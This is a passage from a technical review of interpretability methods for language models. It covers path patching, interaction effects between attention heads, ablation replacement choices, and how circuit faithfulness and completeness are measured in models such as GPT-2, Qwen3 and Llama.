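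GIM estimates what would happen if interacting attention scores changed together, and how it ranks against other methods depends heavily on the test. It chose better circuits than earlier gradient methods in the benchmark described earlier. But when Zhang and Wang compared its scores with the effects of patching single heads, it did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2's name task, its error for the five most important heads was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. In the same paper, GIM did better across all the heads of Pythia-410M on factual prompts, with an error of 2.6% against 4.4%. GIM may therefore be inaccurate mainly for the most important heads.

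Edin and colleagues also tested GIM one layer at a time, replacing more and more of the layer's highest-scoring representations with averages. GIM did clearly better than the other methods in early layers of Llama-3.2-1B, while Integrated Gradients was slightly ahead in the middle and late layers. This test changes many representations together, so it suits a method that accounts for joint changes.

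A method that is more accurate on single parts can still choose worse circuits. Zhang and Wang applied their five-step correction to individual edges and used the scores to build circuits for six combinations of model and task. In five of them, these circuits beat those from plain attribution patching and from Integrated Gradients with all components moving together. The exception was name completion in Gemma-2-2B, where Integrated Gradients scored 3.29 for how much of the model's performance its circuits recovered, and the five-step correction scored 2.15.

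## Measuring one path at a time

Activation patching measures a component's total effect on the output, whatever route it takes. Path patching changes the component's output only where one chosen receiver reads it. This can distinguish cases that patching whole components can't. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two arrangements that look the same when researchers patch component A and then component B. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's output and boosts or cancels it. Path patching can distinguish them because A has a direct path to the output only in the second.

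### The procedure

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the name-completion task backwards from the output. They paired each original sentence with a version that has three unrelated names. To measure how a "sender" head affects a receiver, they did the following:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender the output it had on the other prompt. Hold every other attention head at its original output, and recompute the MLP layers and normalization.
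3. Record what reaches the receiver in this run. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of another head, or the final residual stream.
4. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver's input replaced by the recorded value. Everything after the receiver responds normally.
5. Compare the output with the original one, and average over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Patching the three name mover heads caused the largest drops when the final residual stream was the receiver. Wang and colleagues then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found four earlier heads that mattered on that path. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the repeated name, so these heads normally reduce that attention. Patching the four heads along every path at once would have shown that they matter, but not that they work through the queries.

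The method can also show that two heads don't work in sequence. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied prompts whose examples lead Pythia-1B to a wrong label. Direct logit attribution (DLA) picked out two heads that wrote strongly towards the wrong answer. The path between them carried only 1.6% of the effect, so they seem to act in parallel.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, writes the effect of the connection from i to j on an output measure M as

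s_ij = M(original run) − M(original run with the connection i → j patched)

Path patching measures what the model would have done on the original prompt if the receiver had got the sender's output from the other prompt and all its other inputs had stayed the same. The researcher runs the real model with real activations, so the result involves no extrapolation from a slope and no errors from a substitute layer. The only uncertainty in the average comes from the choice of prompts. However, the patched run combines activations from two prompts, and there may be no single prompt that would produce that combination.

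Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. Suppose a network has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Its output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Replacing only the x in the f₀(x) inside f₁ patches the path through both layers. Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, so the 24 attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small give 2²⁴, or about 17 million, even without separating paths by head or token position. Researchers have to choose which paths to test, so they usually don't measure the ones they didn't think of.

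### Why exact effects need not add up

Suppose one path supplies a, another supplies b, and the logit is a × b. If a and b are both 2, the logit is 4. Setting a to zero costs 4, and so does setting b to zero. The two costs sum to 8, but setting both to zero costs only 4. All three measurements are exact, so more precision wouldn't close the gap. If a changes by δa and b by δb, the logit changes by

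b × δa + a × δb + δa × δb

With both changes equal to −2, this is −4 − 4 + 4 = −4. The first two terms are the effects of the separate patches. The third is a cross term, which appears only when both paths change. Products like this are common in transformers. An attention head multiplies what it copies by an attention weight, so a path into its value affects one factor and a path into its query affects the other.

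Second-order corrections to attribution patching omit the same kind of term when computed separately for each component. Zhang and Wang note that patching components i and j together adds the term δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j, where H_ij measures how the slope for one component changes as the other moves. In the example, H_ij is 1, so the term is (−2) × (−2) = 4, which equals the gap. The number of calculations needed to measure this term for all pairs grows with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads form 523,776.

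Measuring pairs of components may not be enough either. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their individual effects plus one interaction for every subset of two or more. For the 26 heads in the name-completion circuit, that is about 67 million interactions.

The sum of single effects can be smaller or larger than the joint effect. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. In the product example, the sum was twice the joint effect. A researcher who has only the single effects can't tell whether their sum is too small or too large.

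### Choosing the base prompt

A path's measured effect also depends on which prompt the model runs on and which one supplies the patch. Suppose a and b are both 2 on the first prompt and both 0 on the second. Putting the second prompt's a into the first run lowers the logit from 4 to 0, but putting the first prompt's a into the second run leaves the logit at 0 because b is still 0.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the difference between the two directions is always an interaction between the component and the rest of the model:

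interaction = Y(both original) − Y(only a original) − Y(only b original) + Y(neither original)

Here Y is the output, and the formula gives 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4. They measured this interaction for whole heads in GPT-2 small, and the same algebra applies to a path. Giving the name mover L9H9 its output from a sentence with unrelated names reduced the correct name's lead by only 0.29 logits. Putting its original output into the run on unrelated names increased the lead by 2.58 logits. L9H9 ranks 12th of 144 heads by the first measure and 1st by the second.

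Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 when the researchers disrupted them in the original run. But restoring any one of them in the run on unrelated names had little effect, because the other heads it works with were still processing a sentence without a repeated name.

Choosing a more similar second prompt makes the two directions agree better, but it changes what the experiment can detect. Across heads, the rank correlation between the two directions was 0.51 with unrelated names and 0.92 when the second prompt only swapped the two names. But the swapped prompt still repeats a name, so patching from it reveals little about how the model detects repetition. Head L5H5, which ranked second with unrelated names, dropped out of the top 26 with swapped names.

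The direction can even change how many paths appear to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a neuron combines it with "Peace". If the model runs on random words, restoring two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to recover the answer. The restored head then passes the right signal to the neuron. If the model runs on the original phrase, the researcher must leave three paths intact to preserve the answer when corrupting the rest: those two and the one from the head to the neuron.

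### Choosing what to hold fixed

A "path" in these experiments usually includes several routes through the model. Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLP layers, so their direct path from a head to the output includes every route through later MLP layers. The direct effect defined at the start of this report excludes those routes, so the two measurements can differ for the same head.

Gao and Gao give an example from their work on how Qwen3-4B labels new sentences. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 write the class of the new sentence. Gao and Gao replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt whose new sentence belongs to the other class, and measured the change in the model's preference for the right label. They then repeated the patch while holding various later components at their original values.

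| Held at original values | Effect of the patch (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −0.53 |
| Late MLP layers | −0.66 |
| Attention queries, layers 24–29 | −0.14 |
| Attention queries, layers 24–35 | −0.04 |
| Attention queries, layers 24–35, and late MLP layers | −0.01 |

The queries clearly carry most of the effect. The role of the MLP layers depends on what else the researchers hold fixed. When attention is free to change, holding the MLP layers fixed increases the effect by 0.13, so they normally oppose the change. When the queries are already held fixed, holding the MLP layers fixed too reduces the remaining effect by 0.03. This suggests that the MLP layers slightly support the change, though a difference that small could be noise. A single number for the path through the MLP layers would therefore be incomplete without a list of the other components held fixed.

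### Three routes out of the reader heads

Gao and Gao's direct accounting suggested a simple relay from the reader heads to the late copier heads and then to the logits. To test this connection, they paired each prompt with one in which a sentence belongs to the other class. They first replaced the outputs of twenty reader heads with those from the second prompt. They then also held the inputs of the late attention heads fixed, and finally those of the late MLP layers as well. They ran the test on three models, and the table gives the results for prompts that use rare words as labels.

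| Change in the preference for the right label (nats) | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole prompt changed | −1.80 | −2.05 | −1.92 |
| Twenty readers patched | −1.08 | −2.16 | −0.86 |
| Readers patched, late attention held | −0.81 | −1.38 | −1.02 |
| Readers patched, late attention and MLP layers held | −0.39 | −0.79 | −1.09 |

In Qwen3-4B, the readers carry 60% of the change. Holding late attention fixed removes a quarter of their effect, so the path to the copiers is real. Holding the late MLP layers fixed as well removes another 39%, and the other 36% remains. The relay that Gao and Gao first described is therefore the smallest of three routes on these prompts. On prompts with more ordinary made-up labels such as "foo", each route carried about a third of the effect.

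These shares depend partly on the order of the holds. Some influence passes through both late attention and late MLP layers, and all of it counts toward whichever is held first, in this case attention. Some of the final third, which Gao and Gao describe as going straight to the logits, may pass through other components in the readers' own layers, because they held only layers 30 to 35.

SmolLM3-3B gave a similar split. In Llama-3.2-3B, the holds removed none of the effect, which grew slightly. Gao and Gao conclude that this model's readers reach the logits without a late relay. That is the simplest explanation, but a hold measures only the net effect of the routes it blocks. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that if one path carries a signal and another carries its negative, patching either one alone changes the output, but patching both does not. Similarly, some late components in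 Llama could pass on the readers' signal while others cancel it.

A successful path patch therefore shows that a route has some effect, but not that it is the main or only route. Gao and Gao found the same with another connection in Qwen3-4B, where a signal that some label has occurred twice makes the readers attend to the labels. They ablated the heads that detect repeats and added this signal to prompts without a repeated label, which left the preference for the right label 0.58 nats above its original value. Removing the signal from only the readers' queries reduced this to 0.43 nats, while removing a random direction had no effect. This confirms the path through the queries, but they estimate that it carries only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect. The rest travels through components they haven't identified.

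A well-established explanation can cover a minority of the paths that matter. In the standard explanation of induction heads, one head records the previous token and a later head uses that record to find and copy what came next. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model by feeding the original text through the paths in the explanation and other text through the remaining paths into two induction heads. A score of 100% means that the loss on every token stays the same, and 0% means that the explanation does no better than treating the two heads as irrelevant. The standard explanation scored 28%. Adding paths for other first-layer heads, for matches several tokens long and for a general tendency to repeat earlier words raised the score to 73.5%.

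### Testing several paths together

Researchers can recover some of what single tests miss by changing several paths or components at once. Gong and colleagues did this with the before-and-after comparison they used to find backup heads. In the product example, b has an effect of 4 while a is present and 0 once a is removed, and the difference is the interaction that the separate tests missed. Gong and colleagues prove that this comparison captures the sum of all interactions between the candidate and the removed set, however many heads those interactions involve, without measuring each one.

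This comparison takes only two runs per candidate and two shared runs, or 284 for the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small. But the researcher has to know which set of heads to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, their method ranked a backup above an ordinary head only about 40% of the time, worse than chance. The comparison also gives only a total, so it doesn't show which of the removed heads the candidate interacts with.

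*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) patches many sampled sets of heads instead of assuming a known set. It pins other heads at their values from the base run and averages the results. If a head and its backup fall into the same set, patching them together measures their joint effect. If the backup is pinned instead, it can't compensate. The benefit of pinning varied between models and was largest in Qwen3. Trying every combination becomes impractical as the number of heads grows, so the method can miss an interaction that its samples don't include.

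Another option is to define path contributions so that they must sum to the change in output. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) does this for a model of the retina with 16,384 paths, and the median error in the sum is 0.016%. As with other attributions that sum exactly, a path's contribution may differ from the effect of patching that path alone.

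Researchers have to repeat path patching for every sender and receiver, which also encourages shortcuts. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) uses two quick pruning scores to discard heads that seem unimportant, then runs path patching on the rest. This shrinks the search by 56% on average and cuts the computation by 60 to 93%, and the resulting circuits overlap substantially with those from the full search. But one of the scores depends on how much a head's activations differ between the two prompts, and neither involves removing other heads first. The pruning could therefore discard a backup head that matters only after another head fails, before path patching can test it.

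## Testing whether the parts found account for the behaviour

Attribution and patching produce a list of parts that seem to matter. Even if every part on the list belongs there, the list may leave out much of the mechanism. Researchers check for this by treating the listed parts as a circuit and testing it as a whole.

### Keeping the circuit and removing it

Let F(M) be the full model's average score on a task, such as the right name's lead over the wrong one. F(C) is the score when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit C, and F(M without C) is the score when they ablate the circuit itself. F(∅) is the score with every candidate part ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use these to define

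faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

completeness = (F(M without C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the fully ablated model scores 0. If the circuit alone scores 3.2 and the model without the circuit scores 1, then faithfulness is 0.8 and completeness is 0.25.

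A circuit can get perfect scores on both and still lack a part. Suppose a model succeeds if part A works and at least one of B and D works, and someone proposes the circuit {A, B}.

| Test | Full model | Circuit {A, B} | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the circuit | 1 | 1 | Faithful |
| Remove the circuit from the model | 1 before, 0 after | – | Complete |
| Remove B from both | 1 | 0 | Incomplete |

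The removal test does not detect D because removing A is enough to stop the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' stricter test requires |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit. This test detects D because the gap is 1 when K contains only B.

Wang and colleagues' own circuit for name completion, with 26 attention heads, kept 87% of GPT-2 small's lead for the right name. When they removed random subsets of heads, or whole groups with the same role, from both the circuit and the model, the two mostly stayed close. But a greedy search for subsets that would separate them found some for which they differed by most of the original lead. There are too many subsets to check them all, so such a search can find failures but can't rule them out. Many later studies use only the removal test, partly because a small sample of subsets may be unrepresentative. The removal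 test takes much less computation, but it can miss failures like those the greedy search found.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, blame incomplete circuits mainly on parts that can stand in for one another. They classify a component's incoming connections as AND, OR or ADDER gates, and illustrate these with a toy model in which two heads, A₁ and A₂, feed one component. Each head outputs 1, except in the ADDER case, where A₂ outputs 1.5. The component computes ReLU(x − 1) for AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for OR, and ReLU(x) for ADDER, where x is the sum of the two heads' outputs.

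| A₁ | A₂ | AND | OR | ADDER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | Active | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Active | Removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Removed | Active | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most circuit searches start from the original run and corrupt one part at a time, a procedure called noising. In the OR column, the behaviour is lost only when both heads are removed. A method such as attribution patching, which scores each head while the other is active, therefore gives both a score of zero and discards them. A greedy search such as ACDC permanently leaves out each part whose removal has little effect, so it discards whichever head it tests first and keeps the other.

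Denoising does the reverse, starting from the corrupted run and restoring one part at a time. Restoring either head switches on the OR gate, but the AND gate stays off unless both are restored. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

These labels depend on which prompt counts as the original. Exchanging the two prompts turns noising into denoising, so every AND gate becomes an OR gate and vice versa. The labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some ADDER edges will be labelled AND. Chen and colleagues kept the same number of edges in both searches, which mislabelled acceptably few by their own measure.

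Chen and colleagues tested the combined search on GPT-2 small with three tasks: name completion, choosing a later year, and grammatical agreement. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same number of edges found by noising alone. The difference was largest for attribution patching, as expected from the truth table. For ACDC and a method that learns which edges to keep, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the originals. They accept that the benefit so far is largely theoretical.

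On name completion, the OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, and the AND gates joined heads with different functions. For instance, an induction head needed input both from a head that detects repeated words and from one that tracks the previous word. This fits earlier findings about these heads. Chen and colleagues also removed one or two edges into the same component. Removing one OR edge barely changed the output, but this was almost guaranteed, since they had labelled those edges OR because noising showed no large effect. The more informative result is that removing a second edge added little damage at AND gates and much more at ADDER gates.

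Scoring components one at a time can hide important groups, even though real components rarely behave like perfect switches. Gao and Gao ablated 288 attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B one at a time, on a task where the model labels a new sentence after seeing labelled examples. No head changed the model's preference for the right label by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by less than 0.03. They then ablated the 24 heads that seemed to lower the preference most, all together and on new prompts. The preference rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. The single scores were therefore useful for ranking the heads, but discarding every head with a small effect would have meant discarding all of them.

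Adding up the scores of individual parts can miss their combined effect. In two layers of Qwen3-4B, the effects of separately removing each head that Gao and Gao hadn't yet named almost cancelled, summing to −0.01 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. Removing all of these heads together lowered the preference by 0.36 nats. Removing some of them alone had raised the preference, but this benefit disappeared when the others were also removed.

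### Choosing what replaces the missing parts

All of these tests depend on what researchers substitute for the outputs they remove. Gao and Gao found this when they tested their whole circuit in Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads. They kept the named heads and replaced the output of every other head at the final position. Earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the labels and the classes stored with them, but not how it stores them.

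The table gives the model's preference for the right label, in nats. "Matched" values are either averaged over prompts of the same kind with the same pair of labels or taken from one other such prompt.

| Heads kept | Replacement for the others | Rare-word labels | Labels such as "foo" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | – | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 67 named | Average over natural text | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| 67 random | Average over natural text | −0.83 | −0.79 |
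| None | Average over natural text | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| 79 named | Matched average | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 79 named | Matched single prompt | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| About 79 random | Matched single prompt | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | Matched single prompt | 0.19 | −0.14 |

With the other heads' outputs replaced by their averages over natural text, the named heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all. These averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' usual outputs as averages over the task's own prompts. Gao and Gao think replacing a thousand heads this way put the final position in a state that the late layers had never received as input. If so, the failure is only weak evidence that they named the wrong heads.

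With matched replacements, the named heads, which numbered 79 after a search for missing ones, clearly did better than random heads. In Gao and Gao's summary, these heads preserve about 60% of the original preference. From their figures, the share is 60 to 77% when the replacements are averages and 49 to 59% when they come from single prompts. Subtracting the score with no heads kept, as in Arora and colleagues' formula, changes the single-prompt shares from 59% and 49% to 51% and 59%, which reverses the order of the two label types.

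In their first attempt at matching, they mistakenly took replacement values from the next prompt in the dataset, which often contained the same sentences with a different pair of invented labels. The replaced heads could therefore still carry information about the right answer. For labels such as "foo", the circuit seemed to exceed the full model by 0.49 nats, but with properly matched prompts it fell short by 0.28 nats.

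Even well-matched averages test something different from single prompts, because averaging removes most of the other heads' evidence about the answer, while a value from a single prompt supplies evidence for that prompt's answer, which is the wrong label about half the time. When the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", many heads outside the circuit carried this evidence, and the circuit scored 0.5 to 0.9 nats lower with single prompts than with averages. A low score with single prompts could therefore mean that the circuit is too weak to overcome misleading input from the rest of the model, even if it works when the rest is neutral.

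Replacement values from a closely paired prompt can also hide part of a circuit, as they did when the second sentence only swapped the two names. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a model must track whether a Python variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the components that copy the name have similar values in both, and swapping those values makes the components look irrelevant. Replacing the values with averages over ordinary code shows that they matter.

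The choice of replacement values can change whether a circuit appears to account for the behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models. With replacement values from corrupted prompts, which they had also used to find the circuits, every circuit in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. With average values, accuracy ranged from 14 to 68% depending on the model, and with zeros the largest models fell to near chance. They also cite Miller and colleagues (2024), who found that faithfulness scores are sensitive to the ablation method and that a circuit can score well on average but fail on individual inputs.

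### Circuits that score above the full model

Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are meaningful words, bringing the total to 189. With single matched prompts as replacements, these heads produced a preference of 2.40 nats on rare-word labels and 1.44 nats on labels such as "foo", each more than twice the full model's. Random sets stayed far below the full model. The final circuits for SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B also matched or exceeded their full models.

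A score above the full model's means that the removed parts were, on balance, opposing the answer. Gao and Gao had already identified heads they call brakes, which write against the label the model saw most recently, and many of the remaining late heads seem to have a similar effect. The searches probably contributed too. They looked mainly for heads whose removal lowers the preference, so they were more likely to leave out heads that oppose the answer.

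The larger circuit, with 189 heads, supports the claim that these heads are enough to find the right label when earlier positions are left intact, but it is a poor copy of the model. On rare-word labels, it differs from the full model by 1.26 nats, compared with 0.47 for the 79 heads and 0.98 for a random set. It is therefore less faithful than random heads by the absolute difference that Wang and colleagues use. Gao and Gao call it complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, meaning that removing the other heads in those layers doesn't hurt performance. That is a claim about sufficiency, and it doesn't imply that the circuit and the model would respond alike if someone removed part of the circuit from both.

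Averaging can also give a perfect score to a circuit that doesn't match the model on any prompt. Suppose the model favours the right answer by 1 nat on each of two prompts, while the circuit favours it by 2 nats on one and 0 on the other. Both average 1 nat, so the faithfulness score is 100%, although the circuit is off by 1 nat each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead average the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's output probabilities. KL divergence can't be negative, so an overshoot on one prompt can't cancel a shortfall on another.

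### Neurons, sparse weights and learned features

The circuits described so far consist mostly of attention heads, each of which can do several jobs. Smaller units might give cleaner circuits, and Arora and colleagues found that individual MLP neurons work surprisingly well. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four types of sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked neurons with the relevance rules from *RelP*, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the rest with averages. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron separately at each position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences.

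The circuit looks much larger when its connections are counted as well as its neurons. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and removed individual connections between them. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80% faithfulness. A list of neurons therefore scores highly partly because the test leaves the connections between them intact, including many that nobody has explained. The test also covers only MLP neurons, so it doesn't show that anyone understands what the attention layers contribute.

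Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI reduced the number of connections by training new models on Python code with most weights set to zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance, and removing it severely damaged performance.

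However, the team acknowledges that its circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test from 2022 with two requirements:

- If an explanation treats two activations as having the same meaning, swapping them shouldn't affect performance.
- If it treats a part as irrelevant, replacing that part's activation with any value it takes on ordinary text shouldn't affect performance.

Replacing irrelevant parts with their average tests only one such value, and early experiments suggested that the full requirement was much harder to meet. To test the other requirement, the researchers forced each activation in a circuit to take one of two values, as if each feature were either on or off. This worked for some tasks but not all. They also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final logits before measuring its loss. This can correct over- or underconfidence in the circuit, so the scores measure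 how well it distinguishes the answers, not whether it reproduces the model's confidence.

For circuits built from learned features, the score depends on how the test treats reconstruction errors. Sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activations as combinations of a few features, miss part of each activation. Arora and colleagues allowed this missing part to join a circuit as a node in their comparison if its attribution was large enough. A feature circuit can then be faithful partly because of information that none of its features explain, as with error nodes in attribution graphs. A neuron circuit has no such node because it uses the model's own activations.

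Good scores don't guarantee good features either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders whose feature directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A faithful feature circuit should therefore be compared with one built from these nearly random features.

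### Different circuits for the same computation

A circuit that passes these tests may not be the only one that would. Bayat Makou and colleagues examined this with a task in which the model sees five random words, a target, ten other words and the first five words again, and must then produce the target. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and extracted a circuit three times per condition, with new words each time.

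Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, which could suggest that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. To test this, the researchers started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges found in only one. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the extra edges came from and by 73 points on the others. By themselves, the extra edges produced no correct answers. They seem to help the model copy words of any frequency.

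Repeated extractions from the same band also differed. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other extractions' data as on its own. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most one correct answer in 225 in the other six. This resembles the example with A, B and D. Every circuit contains something essential, so it passes the removal test, but the search picks the rest of its edges from interchangeable alternatives.

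The tests could have detected a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The same procedure then found circuits that differed in both structure and function. Their negative result applies only to connections between whole components, so the tests could have missed specialized features inside an attention head.

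Many studies select particular edges but then evaluate the circuit with every outgoing connection of the components involved. This shortcut hides much of the variation. In the largest model, the edges shared by all five conditions gave an accuracy of about 12%. Keeping all outgoing connections from the same components raised accuracy by 85 points, but that higher score is for a much larger circuit than the one the search selected.

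OR gates explain part of the instability. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that differed between each pair. For name-completion circuits with 1,000 edges, adding denoising reduced the average difference by about 22 edges for ACDC and 90 for learned masks, but only 5 for attribution patching. Attribution patching varied less to begin with, probably because it misses the interchangeable edges in OR gates on every run. A method's results can therefore be stable but incomplete.

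Stability across random seeds also doesn't imply stability across prompts. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues found that gradient-based attribution scores vary greatly between inputs. Averaging over more prompts should reduce this noise, but it can't recover parts whose gradients are near zero on every prompt.

One practical remedy is to run the search several times and keep the edges that most runs select, which gives a more reproducible circuit. In the copying task, for every model except the smallest, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges shared by all five and the complete circuits. But if the search consistently selects one route over an equally good alternative, the resulting circuit will still be biased towards that route.

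### From tested prompts to other inputs

A test on a sample of prompts supports only a statistical claim about prompts drawn in the same way. If a model gets none of 225 independent examples right after a circuit is removed, its true accuracy without the circuit is below about 1.3% with 95% confidence, because a higher accuracy would produce at least one correct answer more than 95% of the time. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the name-completion circuit can fail systematically on some harmless inputs, even though its average score is good.

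Guaranteeing that a circuit is faithful requires proving an upper bound on |F(C) − F(M)| for every input in a stated set, and specifying which replacement values the bound covers. The proofs by Gross and colleagues cover every possible input, but only for very small one-layer models. They also guarantee the model's accuracy, not its agreement with a circuit, and two networks that are both 95% accurate can make their mistakes on different inputs.

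Another approach is to use the explanation to predict failures nobody has yet observed. In one weight-sparse model, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit estimates the depth of nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If that is how the model works, a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The weight-sparse model also closed a flat list with two brackets when a comment before the list contained an unmatched bracket. A faithfulness score on the original prompts would not have revealed either mistake, because the model and the circuit both handle those prompts well.
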